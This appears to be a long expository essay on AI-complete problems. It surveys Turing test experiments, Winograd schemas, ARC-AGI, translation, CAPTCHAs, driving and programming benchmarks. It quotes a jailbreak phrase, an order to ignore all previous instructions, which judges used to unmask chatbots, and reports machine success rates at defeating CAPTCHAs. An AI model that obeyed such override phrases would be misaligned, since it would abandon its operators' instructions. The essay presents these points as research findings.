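Turing never set a clear pass mark. He started from a parlour game in which a man tries to convince a judge that he is a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, the well-known figures of five minutes and 70 percent come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing expected that by then an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. The organizers of the 2014 event that made the chatbot Eugene Goostman famous treated this prediction as the pass mark, so it needed to fool only 30 percent of the judges. Recent experiments mostly use a stricter mark and pass a machine if judges do no better than guessing.

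The first tests of large language models used a simpler game, in which the judge talks to one hidden party and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced judges it was human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54 percent for GPT-4, 67 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA.

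A score of 50 percent is hard to interpret in this version, because suspicious judges will reject many real people and trusting ones will accept many machines. If the judge instead questions a person and a machine side by side, knowing that exactly one is human, guessing gives 50 percent however suspicious or trusting the judge is.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments of this three-party kind. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the same two and a third, longer experiment. The first two involved 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed messages to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five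 minutes, then picked the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

The language models played under one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

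| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |

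GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 73 percent of its five-minute games when given the persona. It won 36 percent with the minimal prompt, which would still have met the 2014 organizers' threshold.

ELIZA served as a check that the judges were trying. Judges choosing at random would have picked it as the human half the time, but the actual judges did so in only 23 percent of the five-minute games. This check matters because a machine "passes" if its score does not differ significantly from 50 percent, and careless judges would produce that result for any machine. Llama's 45 percent among the undergraduates counts as a pass only because it was not significantly different from 50 percent, whereas GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups.

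ELIZA also did about as well as GPT-4o, which is odd for a program of its age. Some judges chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. They were comparing each witness with their own expectations of how people and AI systems behave, and a primitive program can accidentally differ from the AI they expect.

### What the judges asked

The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete depends on the judge's freedom to ask anything, but judges in these experiments made little use of that freedom. Jones and Bergen report that 61 percent of games included small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 percent included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. The scores are therefore based on conversations in which chess, mathematics and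 medical diagnosis hardly came up.

Judges did best when they typed nonsense or used a "jailbreak," a message such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. The researchers suggest that such answers are easy to imitate because models' training data contain so much writing about love and the feel of the wind.

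Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human, so a machine with more knowledge than any human has to hide most of it to pass. The imagined machine that answers a question about liver disease with "No idea, sorry" would therefore have been playing well. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

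This is more than a trick because, as Jones and Bergen argue, a machine in the three-party game has to seem more human than about half of the real people it faces, and a few typing errors will not achieve that. But nobody told the human witnesses to play a character. The researchers acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

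The importance of the persona prompt is harder to assess. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the claim that these systems passed. But for judging general intelligence, it also matters who worked out how to pass. The researchers did much of that work by trying five prompts and seven models beforehand and keeping the best combination.

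### Longer games, another language and speech

The 15-minute experiment gave judges more time to probe. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, and nobody could finish early. A typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59 percent of its games. It is unclear whether the extra time explains the drop from GPT-4.5's 76 percent, because the model also changed. Llama played at both lengths, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 to 56 percent in the longer games.

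*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that Turing set no time limit for the game itself, yet every implementation it reviews imposed one. It also cites another three-party experiment, in which the judge identified the chatbot in nine of ten games. A judge who guessed would do that well only about 1 percent of the time, so the result is probably not luck. With so few games, though, it is hard to tell whether the result was due to the model, the prompt or the judge.

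Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, addressed both time and prompting in a Finnish-language experiment. They expected the machine to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

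The 36 games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, although judges asked only about five questions on average. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers calculated a score by subtracting the number of incorrect verdicts from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total number of games. A score of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and 0 means that judges did no better than chance. The score was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03, and the model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance.

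The criterion was a score not significantly different from zero, which is easier to meet in a small experiment. The published average and spread give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36. If no judge were undecided, the upper end would correspond to judges being right 68 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model was hard to detect, but weaker evidence that it was undetectable.

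Still, it partly answers the objection about the persona, because the model worked out for itself how to seem human from a description of the game. It also shows how much the results depended on the judges' theories about how to tell a human from a machine. Judges relied on language in a third of the exchanges, and in those they were wrong more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial verb form as signs of a human. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but judges used them in only 14 percent of exchanges.

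Machines were easier to spot when they had to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 percent of recorded dialogues correctly overall and 84 percent of those between a person and a machine. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 percent. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language models joined three-minute group chats, four to a room, and everyone, including the models, was asked to name the humans. Participants sometimes mistook models for people.

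### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a different test in 2011, partly because of evasion and play-acting. It consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and is named after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in the early 1970s. A well-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

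In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Grammar does not help, because both readings are grammatical in both sentences. Simple word statistics should not help either, because the sentences differ by only one word, so a program that had learned to favour "trophy" in this setting would get one right and the other wrong. Levesque and his colleagues also wanted to exclude sentences such as "The cat ignored the sofa because it was sleepy," which a program could solve by knowing only that sofas are never sleepy. The remaining sentences seemed to require the solver to imagine the situation, as the translator had to with the box and the pen.

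At a competition in 2016 the best program got 58 percent right, not far above random guessing. Three years later several systems had passed 90 percent. These were language models that had been trained to predict missing words in large amounts of text, then trained further on similar pronoun problems. Much of this extra training material came from *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of about 44,000 problems by Sakaguchi and colleagues. They wrote a filter to remove problems that a program could answer from word associations alone, and on the remaining problems the best system scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people.

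The original sentences contained clues their designers had not intended. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, so guessing would score 25 percent instead of 50. Under their stricter conditions, popular language models without the extra training did no better than chance.

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) with Kocijan and others. They accept that AI systems had beaten the test but deny that the systems had acquired human common sense. The test was a surrogate for common sense, chosen because it seemed impossible to pass without it. The systems that beat it in 2019 could not hold a sensible conversation or plan a journey. A high score on these sentences therefore did not require general intelligence, though resolving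 every pronoun that a person can might still require it.

### Questions about pictures

Antol and colleagues called their own task "AI-complete" in *VQA: Visual Question Answering* (2015). A system has to answer an ordinary-language question about an image, such as "What is the mustache made of?" They argued that a good AI-complete task should draw on several kinds of knowledge and have a precise measure of success. Their task combines vision, language and everyday facts. Ten people answered each question, and a machine's answer earned full credit if at least three of them had given the same one.

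People scored 83 percent by this measure, and the best early system scored 58 percent. A system that received the question without the picture still got about half the answers right. Goyal and colleagues explained why in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017). When a question began "Do you see a…", the answer was "yes" 87 percent of the time, because people tend to ask about things that are in the picture. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41 percent of questions that began "What sport is".

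Their remedy resembled a Winograd pair. For each question, they found a second, similar image with a different answer, so a system that ignored the picture would get at least one of the two wrong. This removed many of the shortcuts, but systems kept improving. By 2022, Google's PaLI model scored 84 percent on the balanced version, about what people had scored on the original.

In principle, visual question answering may be as hard as any AI problem, because someone could photograph a written question and ask, "What is the answer?" This would turn question answering into a vision task by the same change of format that Yampolskiy uses for speech. But the questions in the collection are much easier, and most of the answers are a single word.

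Machines can also be compared with people by how human their responses seem, not just by accuracy. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests of whether judges could tell human responses from machine ones in three language tasks and three vision tasks, including object detection and estimating colours. The responses came from 636 people and 37 AI systems. A machine that named every colour exactly might do badly on such a test because its precision would seem inhuman, just as knowing too much does in conversation.

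### Puzzles with new rules

In all the tests so far, a system can benefit from having seen something similar. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to prevent this with a set of puzzles he published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects that stay in one piece.

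For five years language models did badly, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the puzzles. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with roughly 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a real advance but did not consider o3 AGI, partly because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

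The Foundation had already released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules interact or depend on context. The reasoning models of the time scored in the low single digits, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. None of the leading AI models reached 1 percent at release, in part because the scoring penalizes a player that needs many more actions than a person would. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in the Foundation's launch results with 0.37 percent, but after a revision in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent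 in July.

On September 3, the Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. It tested the same model with two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of the game so far it can see. The lower score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

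This could make such a difference because a player who forgets on move 200 what the blue button did on move 10 has to learn it again, and loses points for the extra moves. The Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare across models. The higher score is also real, since better memory is a legitimate advantage, but it reflects the model and OpenAI's memory software together. The same issue arises with GPT-4.5, whose score rose from 36 to 73 percent with a persona prompt, while Astra's rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with the memory software, though neither model itself changed. The Foundation has said it does not claim Astra is AGI.

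Another approach is to let the difficulty rise without limit. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues gave models sequences of digits and asked them to predict the next digit or write a program that generates the sequence. A short program that generates a long sequence has captured its pattern, unlike one that just prints the digits. As the sequences grew more complex, the models' programs became longer and less structured, and some only printed the digits. Newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of its generation, which later systems have far surpassed on other tests. The researchers also judged the models by their own measure of complexity, so the results partly reflect agreement with that measure.

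### Do abilities rise together?

If all these problems were equivalent, one might expect a machine that is good at one to be good at the rest. Several groups have looked for this pattern with *factor analysis*, a statistical method that checks whether a few hidden quantities, called factors, could account for the correlations among many test scores. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the strength of one test's dependence on that factor multiplied by the strength of the other's. For example, two tests with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. Human test scores show a strong general factor, along with narrower ones for skills such as verbal or spatial reasoning.

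Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), examined 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors fitted the scores better than one, and they labelled these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, plus a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because separate factors can correlate and so share a general factor.

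Later studies also found one dominant dimension. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto attribute about 80 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores to a single component. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar component and a second one that set Anthropic's Claude models apart. Those models were better at multi-step computer tasks than their scores in mathematics and vision would suggest.

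These correlations are real, but they are poor evidence that the problems are equivalent. Among children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, not because being taller helps children learn words. Model size, training data and computing power could be similar common causes here. A company that spends ten times as much on training will usually improve translation and arithmetic together, even if neither skill helps with the other. Samples of public models also contain many variants of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 independent models would.

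A correlation also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 percent on translation and 1, 2 and 3 percent on a set of puzzles. The correlation is perfect, yet all three translate well and fail almost all the puzzles. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with very uneven abilities, which models do have. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants access to GPT-4 and found that they worked faster and better on most tasks. On a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

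The ARC-AGI series is a starker case because its tests share the same designers and aim. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 98 percent of the grid puzzles in the first set but scored 0.37 percent on the games in the third. Its near-perfect skill at inferring rules from examples did not carry over to discovering rules by acting. Such gaps can close fast, as Astra's results six months later show.

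The formal definitions of equivalence require a reduction, and grid puzzles reduce to conversation in an obvious way. A judge in a Turing test can type out a small puzzle, using a letter for each colour, and ask for the missing grid. GPT-4.5, which judges preferred to real people in 73 percent of games, solved only about 10 percent of ARC-AGI-1 when the Foundation tested it. Most people can solve the easier puzzles, so typing out a few would probably have exposed it as a machine. This does not refute the proof, since GPT-4.5 could not handle every conversation. It passed because few judges asked such questions.

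## What happened to the problems once called AI-complete

A judge in a Turing test asks a few dozen questions at most. A translation service or a driverless car has to handle whatever it encounters for years, so its record can show things that a short test misses. Translation, CAPTCHAs, driving and programming all once seemed to need general intelligence or something close to it, and machines now do a good deal of all four. The important questions in each case are how general the solution is, whether a narrow or a general system reached it, and what still fails.

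### Translation since "The box was in the pen"

The sentence about the box and the pen is older than the term "AI-complete". It comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who in 1951 became the first full-time researcher in machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he used it in a story about a boy, Little John, who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that this pen was a playpen, although any competent reader would do so automatically.

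Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field of machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know how big pens and toy boxes are. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

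Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, a service that promises human quality needs a human editor. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", arguing that the last 20 percent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would stay out of reach for good. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

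In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed to have matched human quality in translating Chinese news into English. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk soon showed that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they read whole documents rather than single sentences. A mistranslation of an ambiguous word such as "pen" may be noticeable only in the context of the surrounding text.

The best recent evidence comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which tests systems every year on new texts. In 2025 its annotators, mostly professional translators, marked the errors in each translation and for most language pairs gave it a score out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, ranked first among the machines in 14 of 16 language pairs and matched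 or beat the human translation in 10 of those. Human translations finished in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that included one.

The results vary a lot by language. From Czech to Ukrainian, Gemini scored 92.9 and the human translation 90.1. From English to Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 and the human translation 87.5, and human translations also scored higher in Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic. In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but this is weak evidence about human quality because both scores are so low and the annotators barely agreed with one another. Kocmi and colleagues add that their human translators were professionals, but that published or sworn translations go through more checking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a new analysis of some of the 2024 results, also finds machines more accurate than the human reference,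 but the ranking of the systems depended on the scoring method.

The organizers have since made the contest harder. WMT (2026) planned to ask for a formal or informal voice, the terms in a supplied glossary, and the writer's online style, including spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu". One developer's paper, *North Small Translate* (2026), describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" and much easier than the 2026 one. Documents that come with video or screenshots remain difficult. *In the Blind* (2026), an analysis of the 2026 human scores, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots.

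Bar-Hillel's advice that machines should draft translations and people should correct them has held up better than his forecast. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an automatic metric. Human post-editing had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The metric may just favor polished text. Human annotators also marked fewer errors per segment in the post-edited texts (0.81 compared with 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 compared with 0.30), though the two sets of texts only partly overlapped.

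### The two new nurses

Machine translation systems still get some sentences like Bar-Hillel's wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most current systems fail to translate correctly. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation has to mark the nurses' gender, and they must be men because they share a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as feminine.

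Each example comes with written rules that a good translation must satisfy, and a language model checks whether a translation satisfies them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 37 to 44 percent of the main evaluation set depending on which model did the checking. Google Translate passed less than 4 percent. These figures don't measure performance on ordinary text, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. The human translations pass almost by definition, since the person who wrote each one also wrote the rules. A separate group of bilingual annotators still preferred the human translations to Gemini's, by 81 to 77 before they saw the rules and by 91 to 68 afterwards.

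In the most informative result, showing the human-written rules to the translating models raised their average pass rate from 7 percent to 90 percent. It reached only 13 percent when the models had to write their own rules first. Some of the human rules give away the answer, such as which sense of a word is right, so part of the increase is trivial. But the models could evidently produce a correct sentence in most cases once someone pointed out the problem. In many of these examples, noticing that a piece of knowledge matters is harder than having the knowledge, which Bar-Hillel thought machines would lack.

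### CAPTCHAs

Von Ahn and colleagues argued in 2003 that their CAPTCHAs would be useful even if they failed to keep programs out, because whoever broke one would advance AI. CAPTCHAs then became a common example of a task that only people could do.

People were worse at solving CAPTCHAs than the tests' designers had assumed. In *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) gave the same CAPTCHAs to three people at a time, and all three agreed on the answer only 71 percent of the time for image versions and 31 percent for audio versions. A few years later, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest category of Google's distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 99.8 percent accuracy.

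In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published rates for machines.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| Google's picture grids | 81% | 85% |
| hCaptcha's picture grids | 71–81% | 98% |

The comparison is rough because the machine rates came from separate studies, some of which used older versions. The direction is still clear, and in 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported a 100 percent success rate on Google's picture grids. Narrow vision systems produced nearly all of these results.

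Newer CAPTCHAs ask the visitor to drag, rotate or count things over several steps. In 2025, Luo and colleagues found that people solved 93 percent of the puzzles in a collection of 20 such types, while the best AI agent solved 40 percent. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap has probably narrowed. But owners replace their CAPTCHAs when machines get good at them, so CAPTCHAs, unlike a translation test, are not a fixed problem that anyone could finish solving.

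### Driving

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could not easily take over. The turn involved so many factors, they argued, that it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows. That spring, the best entrant in a desert race for driverless vehicles covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. By 2010 Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had promised self-driving cars for years, wrote in 2021 that general self-driving required solving a large part of real-world AI.

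Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The second estimate rests on very few crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 99 percent, though even a 39 percent reduction would be a large improvement on human drivers.

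Deaths are too rare for a comparison on that scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal failures per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of covering M million miles without a fatal failure would be e^(−0.0109M), which falls to 5 percent when M is about 275. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

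The solution is also restricted. Waymo's cars carry passengers only in areas that the company has mapped and approved, while a person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Norway. In uncertain situations, a car can send a question to remote staff, so in Shahaf and Amir's terms, driving still requires a small amount of human computation. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies came late, and some cars sat blocking junctions. Waymo's software had driven more miles than any person ever will, but the company recalled it the same month because cars had driven past stopped school buses, which every learner knows not to do.

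### Programming

Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard and defined it to include requirements the customer never states. Language models now write a large share of the code at the companies that build them. Google's chief executive put the share at more than a quarter of new code in October 2024. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

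These counts come from the companies themselves, and they show who typed the code better than who did the programming. Suppose an engineer spends a week finding out what a program should do, a model writes 10,000 lines in an hour, and the engineer spends two days checking them. The model's share of the code is 100 percent, even though the engineer did most of the work on unstated requirements.

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described an AI-written port of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, faster than any human team works. But a port re-creates an existing program in a new language or on a new platform, so the old program and its tests specify almost everything the new one has to do. Porting therefore suits a machine very well, but it is a poor example of programming in Yampolskiy's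 sense.

The best-known independent tests have failed to settle how much the models can do. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in public software. A model proposes a repair, and hidden tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody can correct the scores by a fixed amount. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, was meant to be more reliable, but an audit discredited it too.

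Programmers' own impressions are no substitute for measuring how much AI tools help them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Afterwards, they estimated that the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer when using them. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their effect.

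| Problem | How general is the solution? | What kind of system reached it? | What still fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Professional level on much written text between well-resourced languages | General language models, and smaller models specialized for translation | Some smaller languages, video and speech, details whose relevance is easy to miss |
| CAPTCHAs | Near-complete for distorted text and common picture grids | Narrow vision systems | Newer multi-step puzzles, at least in 2025 |
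| Driving | Good within approved areas | Narrow systems with remote human help | Unusual events, such as a citywide power cut |
| Programming | Large, well-specified jobs | General language models with extra training on code | Requirements that nobody has written down |

### Were the problems ever AI-complete?

The simplest interpretation of this record is that these problems were never AI-complete. CAPTCHAs are the strongest evidence for this, since a program that reads house numbers has little or no general intelligence. Some translation results support it too. In the 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model specialized for translation, scored 87.1 from English to Czech, compared with 84.5 for the human translation and 88.7 for Gemini, a far larger general model.

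On the difficult examples collected by Zouhar and colleagues, specialized systems do much worse. HY-MT2, a later translation model from the same developer, passed between 2 and 7 percent of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Luna passed between 15 and 23 percent. Contributors saw neither system's output while choosing examples, so the selection did not target either one. If the general model is also much larger, the gap may come from size more than breadth, but it is still what one would expect if most sentences need only skill with language and a minority need wide knowledge of the world. This is close to Bar-Hillel's view, except that he claimed no machine would ever have that knowledge.

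Groppe and Jain argue that machines have solved only restricted versions of AI-complete problems. That accurately describes driving and the porting of existing software. But it is a weak general defence because some restriction always remains, even for people, who translate between only a few languages and drive badly on unfamiliar roads. If the standard is human performance, a machine's restrictions count against it only where a comparable person would do better. The examples of Icelandic translation, school buses and the nurses all meet that condition.

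A third interpretation is that the record supports the original idea. Narrow methods fell short on translation and programming for decades, until general language models succeeded at both. The transformer, the network design behind these models, first appeared in 2017 as a translation system, so work on translation produced the basis for machines that also write code and hold conversations.

The weak point of this reading is the word "general". A language model is broad but can still fall well short of AGI. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best translators in the world and scored under 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The record therefore supports the more modest claim that the hardest parts of translation and programming need broad training. Someone could test even that claim by stripping a general model down to translation alone. If the smaller model still got the nurses right,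 that would suggest that breadth helps in building a translator but that the finished translator doesn't need it.

### When a solved problem stops counting

People who build AI systems have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. This complaint is known as the AI effect, and its best-known form is the computer scientist Larry Tesler's definition of intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If he was right, calling a solved problem "never AI-complete" is just a habit, and critics would have said the same of any problem a machine had solved.

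When critics stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence after a machine masters it, they are sometimes correcting a mistaken theory. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, which showed that chess at that level does not require general intelligence. Continuing to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence would have meant ignoring this evidence.

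That reply works for chess and CAPTCHAs, where the machines that succeeded lacked the other abilities. It is weaker for language models, because the same model translates, programs and answers questions about law. A critic who dismisses each ability as a separate trick has to explain why one training process produced them all. The complaint is also fair against anyone who said that a task required understanding, watched a machine do it, and then withdrew the requirement without saying what they had learned. Bar-Hillel avoided this by naming a sentence, giving its context and saying that no program would ever get it right, so anyone could later check his claim.

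### What gets into the record

Deployment exposes failures that arise only when many cases occur together. A single Waymo car could have crossed safely at a dark traffic light in a test, but the trouble in San Francisco came from requests for help from hundreds of cars in the same hour. Deployment also exposes a system to people who want it to fail, as CAPTCHA designers found, and provides enough cases to measure rare events such as road deaths. The weakness of deployment as a test is that the operator chooses the conditions. Waymo decides which streets its cars serve, and a software team decides which jobs to give a model, so a good record may partly reflect good choices about where to use the machine.

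The driving record is the most trustworthy of the four because American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and injured people file insurance claims without needing the operator's consent. But companies can still file false reports. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators and later admitted that it had filed a false report.

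No such duty exists for code. A company can announce a port that took 11 days and keep quiet about one it abandoned after three months, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed attempts there were for each success. Collections of failures have the opposite bias. The sentence about the nurses entered the *Last Translation Benchmark* because most systems got it wrong, while the thousands of sentences they got right went unrecorded. Neither source gives the rate at which machines fail on ordinary work, a number Bar-Hillel said he did not have in 1960.

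The choice of problems is also biased. Translation and driving attract attention because machines have become good at them. Foreign policy and software brittleness, both on the list Yampolskiy gathered in 2012, get less attention because they remain unsolved.

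## Intellectology and other proposals for a general study of minds

The definition of an AI-complete problem uses people as the standard, as do most of the related tests and records. In 1984 the British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed studying every possible kind of mind. His paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds," began with differences that nobody disputes. Adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees and mice, and all of these from machines. Even two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs.

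### Many boundaries instead of one

Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single line between things with and without minds. The science writer Ball (2022) gives Sloman's alternative: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy." A thermostat reacts to its surroundings, an amoeba adapts to them, and a dog remembers them. Sloman expected many such divisions, running in different directions, so no single scale could rank all systems from mindless to fully minded.

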